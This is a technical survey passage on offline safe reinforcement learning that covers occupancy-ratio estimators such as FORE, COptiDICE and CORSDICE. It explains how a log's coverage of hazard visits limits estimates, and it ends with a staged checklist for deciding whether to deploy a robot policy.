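Training two networks against each other is delicate, and the second has to be flexible enough to detect every error in the first. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) presents FORE, a method that doesn't need the second network. FORE starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. In each round, it weights the logged steps by the current ratio, replaces each step with its logged next state and an action from the new policy, mixes in starting states, and fits a new ratio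 to the result. For the robot, the estimated wet-floor occupancy is 0.09 after one round and 0.18 after two. Each round, if computed exactly, multiplies the KL divergence from the true ratio by γ or less. The networks have to be able to represent the true ratio, but not every intermediate ratio.

No estimator is most accurate on every measure. In a test with 10,000 logged steps, FORE recovered the ratio more accurately than DualDICE and a third method, minimax weight learning. But in estimates of average reward based on these ratios, minimax weight learning had the lowest typical error, at 0.32, compared with 0.43 for FORE and 0.54 for DualDICE.

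FORE's ratio worked much better as a weight on the data for fitted Q-evaluation, which learns the expected return from each state and action. The error was 0.05 with this weighting and about 42,000 without it. A "doubly robust" estimate combines a ratio with a learned return, and is correct if either one is. To estimate hazard visits with any of these methods, the designer sets the reward to 1 in the hazard set and 0 elsewhere.

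### How many hazard visits the log must contain

If the log has too few hazard visits, the estimate will be unreliable even when the ratio is known exactly. Suppose the log has 100,000 independent steps, the new policy's true hazard occupancy is 5%, and the ratio is the same throughout the hazard set.

| Hazard's share of the log | Expected hazard steps | Ratio | Standard error, in percentage points |
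|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 0.001% | 1 | 5,000 | 5 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | no valid estimate |

When hazard steps are rare, the standard error is about 5% divided by the square root of the expected number of those steps. In the third row, 37% of logs contain no hazard step and give an estimate of 0, another 37% contain one and give 5%, and the rest give 10% or more. In the last row, the estimate is 0 whether the new policy would avoid the hazard or spend half its time there.

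Real logs are usually less informative than this because hazard steps cluster. If the old robot stayed on wet floor for ten steps at a time, the 100 wet steps came from only ten visits, and the standard error is about 1.6 points instead of 0.5. The designer also has to estimate the ratio, which adds error. A careful operator's log may be the least useful for checking a new policy because it contains so few mistakes.

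### Coverage

The usual measure of how well a log covers a policy is the largest occupancy ratio over all states and actions. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Ko, Tewari and Hong, 2025) calls this the concentrability coefficient. With the old robot's log, the coefficient is 1.2 for a robot that always goes round, 4 for the new robot and 100 for a robot that always cuts. So the same log can be adequate for judging a cautious policy but nearly useless for judging a reckless one.

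Early theory assumed full coverage, meaning that one finite number bounds this coefficient for every policy. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Linear-Programming with Error-Bound Induced Constraints* (2022) assumes partial coverage, where the log has to cover only one optimal policy. This assumption is much easier to satisfy, but it causes trouble for solvers that adjust a multiplier. Ko and colleagues explain that such a solver has to estimate the cost of every policy it passes through during training. If the log doesn't cover those policies, the cost estimates are unreliable, and so are the changes to the multiplier.

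Their own algorithm works with occupancy ratios and avoids evaluating policies that the log doesn't cover. They prove that it finds a policy that is nearly optimal and nearly meets its limits, with an error that halves when the log is four times as large. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) had reached the same rate for problems with a linear structure. The more general result needs strong assumptions about what the networks can represent. Ko and colleagues show that without those assumptions, a solver can settle on a wrong answer even when its networks could represent the right one.

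### What the log can bound without full coverage

If the new policy takes actions that the log doesn't contain, the data may not determine its hazard occupancy. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues warn against treating this as ordinary noise. Capping large ratios makes an estimate look stable but doesn't supply the missing information. But they overstate the problem when they say that a single gap leaves the two policies with no runs in common. If a robot following the new policy uses an unlogged lift in 10% of its runs, the log is still informative about the other 90%.

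Van der Laan and Kallus show how to use the covered part. Imagine following the new policy until it first reaches a state and action that the log doesn't cover, then stopping. Let h be the hazard occupancy up to that point and m the total occupancy up to that point. The rest, 1 − m, could be entirely safe or entirely hazardous, so

h ≤ d(hazard) ≤ h + (1 − m)

With h = 0.05 and m = 0.98, the new policy spends between 5% and 7% of its time in the hazard set. We can therefore approve it under a limit of 9% and reject it under a limit of 4%, but we can't tell whether it meets a limit of 6%.

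The missing part is the expected value of γ^T, where T is the step at which the policy first leaves the covered region. If the policy always leaves at step 20, the missing part is 0.12 at γ = 0.9 but 0.82 at γ = 0.99. So with long horizons, the bounds are useful only if the policy rarely leaves the covered region.

An estimator that assumes full coverage can hide gaps in the log. Standard FORE forces the estimated occupancies to add up to 1, so it assigns the missing occupancy to states the log does contain. In simulations with 10,000 samples, the version that stops at uncovered pairs estimated the covered occupancies with a median error of 0.03, compared with 1.15 for standard FORE and 0.63 for standard FORE with large ratios capped. The comparison favors the stopping version because only that version was designed to estimate covered occupancies, but it still shows that capping is a poor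 substitute for stopping.

Narrower bounds require assumptions from outside the log. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues describe work in which Khan and coauthors assume that expected outcomes change gradually between similar states. This may be reasonable for a motor's temperature, but not for a robot at the top of a staircase, where a few centimetres can determine whether it falls.

A log without hazard visits can still help if it covers everything the new policy does outside the hazard. Suppose the new policy passes a wet patch using a turn that the old policy made 3,000 times without touching water. If the turns are independent and conditions haven't changed, the chance of touching water on that turn is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

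### Training a policy from the log with COptiDICE

Lee, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *COptiDICE*, train a policy under a cost limit from a log alone. The method works as follows:

1. Write the usual linear program over occupancy measures, with its flow equations and cost limit, and subtract α times a divergence between the new occupancies and the log's. This discourages the policy from relying on poorly covered actions.
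2. Introduce a multiplier λ for the cost limit and a multiplier ν(s) for each flow equation.
3. Replace d with w × d_log, so that every term is an average over logged steps.
4. Solve for w. If the divergence is half of chi-squared, the answer is w = max {0, 1 + e/α}, where e(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ c(s, a) + γ E[ν(s′)] − ν(s).
5. Put this w back into the problem, which leaves one convex minimization over ν and λ.
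6. Turn w into a policy by training a network to imitate the logged actions, each weighted by w.

The quantity e measures how much better an action is than ν(s) predicts for that state, after subtracting the cost penalty. With α = 0.1, the new policy takes an action with e = 0.05 1.5 times as often as it appears in the log, and never takes an action with e at or below −0.1.

Policies trained with this simple version often exceeded the cost limit when the researchers ran them. An error in estimated reward may not matter if the actions are still ranked correctly, but an error in estimated cost directly affects whether a policy meets its limit. Lee and colleagues therefore replace the estimated cost with an upper bound, which is the highest cost they can get by reweighting the logged steps while keeping the KL divergence from the original log below a setting ε and satisfying the flow equations.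 The solver raises λ whenever this upper bound exceeds the limit.

This example uses the same log of 100,000 steps, with the ratio fixed and the flow equations left out for simplicity. If the log has 100 hazard steps, ε = 0.00002 lets the adversary treat them as about 120, which raises the estimate from 5% to 6%. If it has one hazard step, the same ε raises the estimate from 5% to about 18%. If it has none, the upper bound is 0 for any ε, because the adversary can only reweight steps in the log. The bound therefore protects against bad luck in a sample, but not against a hazard missing from the log.

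The bound also has no stated confidence level, because ε is a setting and the calculation takes the ratio as given. *CoinDICE* (2020), which inspired the bound, also optimizes over the ratio, and its own upper bound has the chosen confidence level when the log is large enough.

Lee and colleagues tested COptiDICE on 10,000 small random problems with a cost limit of 0.1. In one set of tests, the policy that produced the log had a cost of 0.09. Fitting a model to the log and solving it exactly severely violated the limit when data were scarce, because the solution exploited errors in the model. COptiDICE without the upper bound did better, and the full method kept to the limit most strictly. In the other set, the logging policy had a cost of 0.11, so staying close to the log made every method more likely to violate the limit. Only the full method generally met the limit, and with little data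 it gave up some reward to do so.

The researchers also tested the method on simulated robots, using logs in which 80% of the runs met the limit. The version without the bound still violated the limit frequently. The full method met it more reliably and earned much more reward than imitating the logs did.

The last step, turning ratios into a policy, can introduce a new error. Ko and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which the estimated ratio leads to the optimal policy if the log is infinitely large. With a finite log, weighted imitation picks the worse policy with a probability that doesn't shrink as the log grows. The designer therefore has to evaluate the policy that imitation produces, because the solver's cost estimate is not for that policy.

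### What "Semi-gradient DICE" found

Later methods made this kind of training more stable with a shortcut from deep reinforcement learning, which treats the next state's value ν(s′) as fixed when adjusting ν(s). They also use states from the log instead of starting states. These "semi-gradient" methods earn high rewards, but Kim, Seo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the simplest one estimates the policy ratio, which compares only the probabilities of actions in each state, instead of the occupancy ratio. Two other semi-gradient methods have similar faults.

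The mistake matters a great deal for a visit limit. The policy ratios of the new delivery robot are 2 for cutting and 0.89 for going round. If the designer uses them as weights, the estimated wet-floor occupancy is

0.009 × 2 + 0.081 × 0.89 = 0.09

This is the old robot's occupancy, and every new policy gets the same estimate. A robot that always cuts has a policy ratio of 10 for cutting and 0 for going round, so its estimate is also 0.009 × 10 = 0.09, although its true occupancy is 0.9. The weights change how often the robot takes each action in a state, but not how often it visits that state. A solver with a limit of 0.09 would therefore accept any policy, and a solver with a lower limit would keep raising its penalty forever.

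Kim and colleagues keep the semi-gradient method for choosing the policy and add a separate calculation of the state ratio, d(s) / d_log(s), from the flow equations. An extra network reduces the error from having only one logged next state and action at a time. Multiplying the state ratio by the policy ratio gives the occupancy ratio, which their full method, CORSDICE, uses to estimate cost and adjust the multiplier.

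They first tested the estimates alone on three simulated walking and running robots. The table shows the typical error in estimated return.

| Estimator | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy ratio only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| With the state ratio added | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |

DualDICE is designed to estimate the right quantity, but on HalfCheetah it had a larger error than the estimator designed for the wrong one, so a sound derivation doesn't guarantee a good estimate with neural networks.

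Kim and colleagues then trained policies on 38 tasks from DSRL, a benchmark for offline safe learning. The average costs below are divided by the limit, so any value above 1 is a violation.

| Method | Safety-Gymnasium: reward, cost | Bullet Safety Gym: reward, cost | MetaDrive: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate all runs | 0.47, 2.36 | 0.69, 1.35 | 0.56, 1.41 |
| Imitate only the safe runs | 0.35, 0.68 | 0.49, 0.84 | 0.45, 0.18 |
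| COptiDICE | 0.48, 1.78 | 0.59, 1.47 | 0.73, 1.58 |
| CORSDICE | 0.40, 0.71 | 0.54, 0.77 | 0.62, 0.85 |

CORSDICE was the only method to meet the limit in all 38 tasks. COptiDICE met it in only 12, but Kim and colleagues may have tested a weaker version, because their formulas for it leave out its upper bound on cost. Imitating only the safe runs did surprisingly well without estimating any ratios. It met the limit in 30 tasks and earned somewhat less reward on average.

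The costs are averages over five training runs, and in ten of the tasks CORSDICE was within 10% of its limit. A designer who trains only one policy may therefore deploy one that exceeds the limit. With tighter limits and more powerful networks, only a version of CORSDICE and an earlier method, FISOR, stayed within the limits in all 26 tasks tested. The CORSDICE version earned more reward than FISOR in two of the three groups of tasks and about the same in the third.

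### Work from 2026

Several newer methods train on a fixed log without adjusting a multiplier. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training with an adjustable multiplier is hard offline and that changing the limit requires retraining the policy. Its method learns to estimate future reward and cost, then picks the action with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. This lets the designer change the limit after training.

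*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) combines reachability with a remaining allowance. It first uses the log to estimate the lowest future cost achievable from each state, ignoring reward. It then builds a new dataset whose states include the remaining allowance, and trains an ordinary offline algorithm on it to maximize reward.

Other work, including *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), requires a cost of exactly zero. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) considers logs that contain no unsafe steps. Since the agent can't learn from these logs what a violation looks like, it also receives a description of the constraint.

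*DexDICE* (2026) learns from two demonstrators, one safe and one skilled. It imitates the skilled one but uses only states and actions that also appear in the safe one's data. This limits which states and actions the new policy may use but not how often it uses them, so it need not be as slow as the safe demonstrator. However, as with a reference policy, even the safe demonstrator's rare behavior has to be acceptable, because the new policy may repeat it on every trip.

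### Deciding whether to deploy

A reviewer with a trained policy, a log and a visit limit can proceed as follows.

Training favors policies whose cost the log happens to underestimate, so the reviewer should set aside part of the log before training and evaluate the final policy on those runs. The policy must not change after this check.

To check coverage of the hazard set, the reviewer counts separate visits to it rather than the time steps spent in it. The standard error is at best about a tenth of the estimate with 100 visits, and about a third with ten. The reviewer then estimates how much of the new policy's occupancy comes after the policy first leaves the region covered by the logged data.

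It helps to compare at least one estimator that uses occupancy ratios with another that learns expected future hazard visits directly, because they tend to fail for different reasons. Some errors are easy to spot, since occupancy ratios can't be negative and must average 1 over the log if coverage is complete. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) reports some negative ratios from DualDICE. It also helps to test each estimator on an older policy with a known hazard rate. That policy should differ from the one that produced the log, because otherwise an estimator that always returns the log's own rate would pass.

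An estimated visit frequency should be reported with an upper confidence bound. Suppose the estimate is 5%, based on 100 independent visits, and the uncovered occupancy is at most 1%. Sampling error puts the 95% upper bound at about 5.9%, and adding the uncovered occupancy raises it to 6.9%, which is within a limit of 9%. If the same estimate came from a single visit, sampling error alone would put the bound at about 24%. These figures treat the ratio as known. CoinDICE also accounts for uncertainty in the ratio, but only where the log has coverage.

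The new policy should be tested in stages, first in a few supervised runs, then in part of the building, and only then in all of it. Each step from the new policy is far more informative than a logged step. If the new policy's true occupancy of the hazard set is 5%, about 1,900 independent steps from it give the same standard error as 100,000 logged steps with 100 in the hazard set. If only about one logged step is in the hazard set, 19 new steps are enough to match the log. The first stage should be small enough that the harm would be tolerable even at the highest hazard rate consistent with the log.

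Reviewers usually look at results as they arrive, but an ordinary confidence bound assumes that they fixed the number of runs in advance. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues describe confidence sequences, which remain valid no matter when the reviewer stops.

Any of the following results should stop deployment:

| Result | Why it should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| The log has no hazard visits and doesn't cover the new policy's actions | An estimate of zero says nothing about the new policy |
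| The upper bound, including uncovered occupancy, is above the limit | The evidence is compatible with a violation |
| Two estimators differ by more than their stated errors | At least one of them is wrong, and the log may not show which |
| An estimator gets a known policy's hazard rate wrong | There is no reason to trust it on an unknown one |
| Hazard visits in a test stage exceed the predicted upper bound, even if they are within the limit | The prediction was wrong, so it can't support the next stage |
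| The policy often reaches states that the coverage check said it would avoid | The log may come from a building that has since changed |

Failing one of these checks doesn't show that the policy is dangerous. If the log lacks coverage, supervised runs can extend it. If the upper bound is too high because hazard visits are scarce, more logged runs or a slightly larger supervised test may lower it. If the estimate itself is above the limit, the policy needs retraining under a lower limit.
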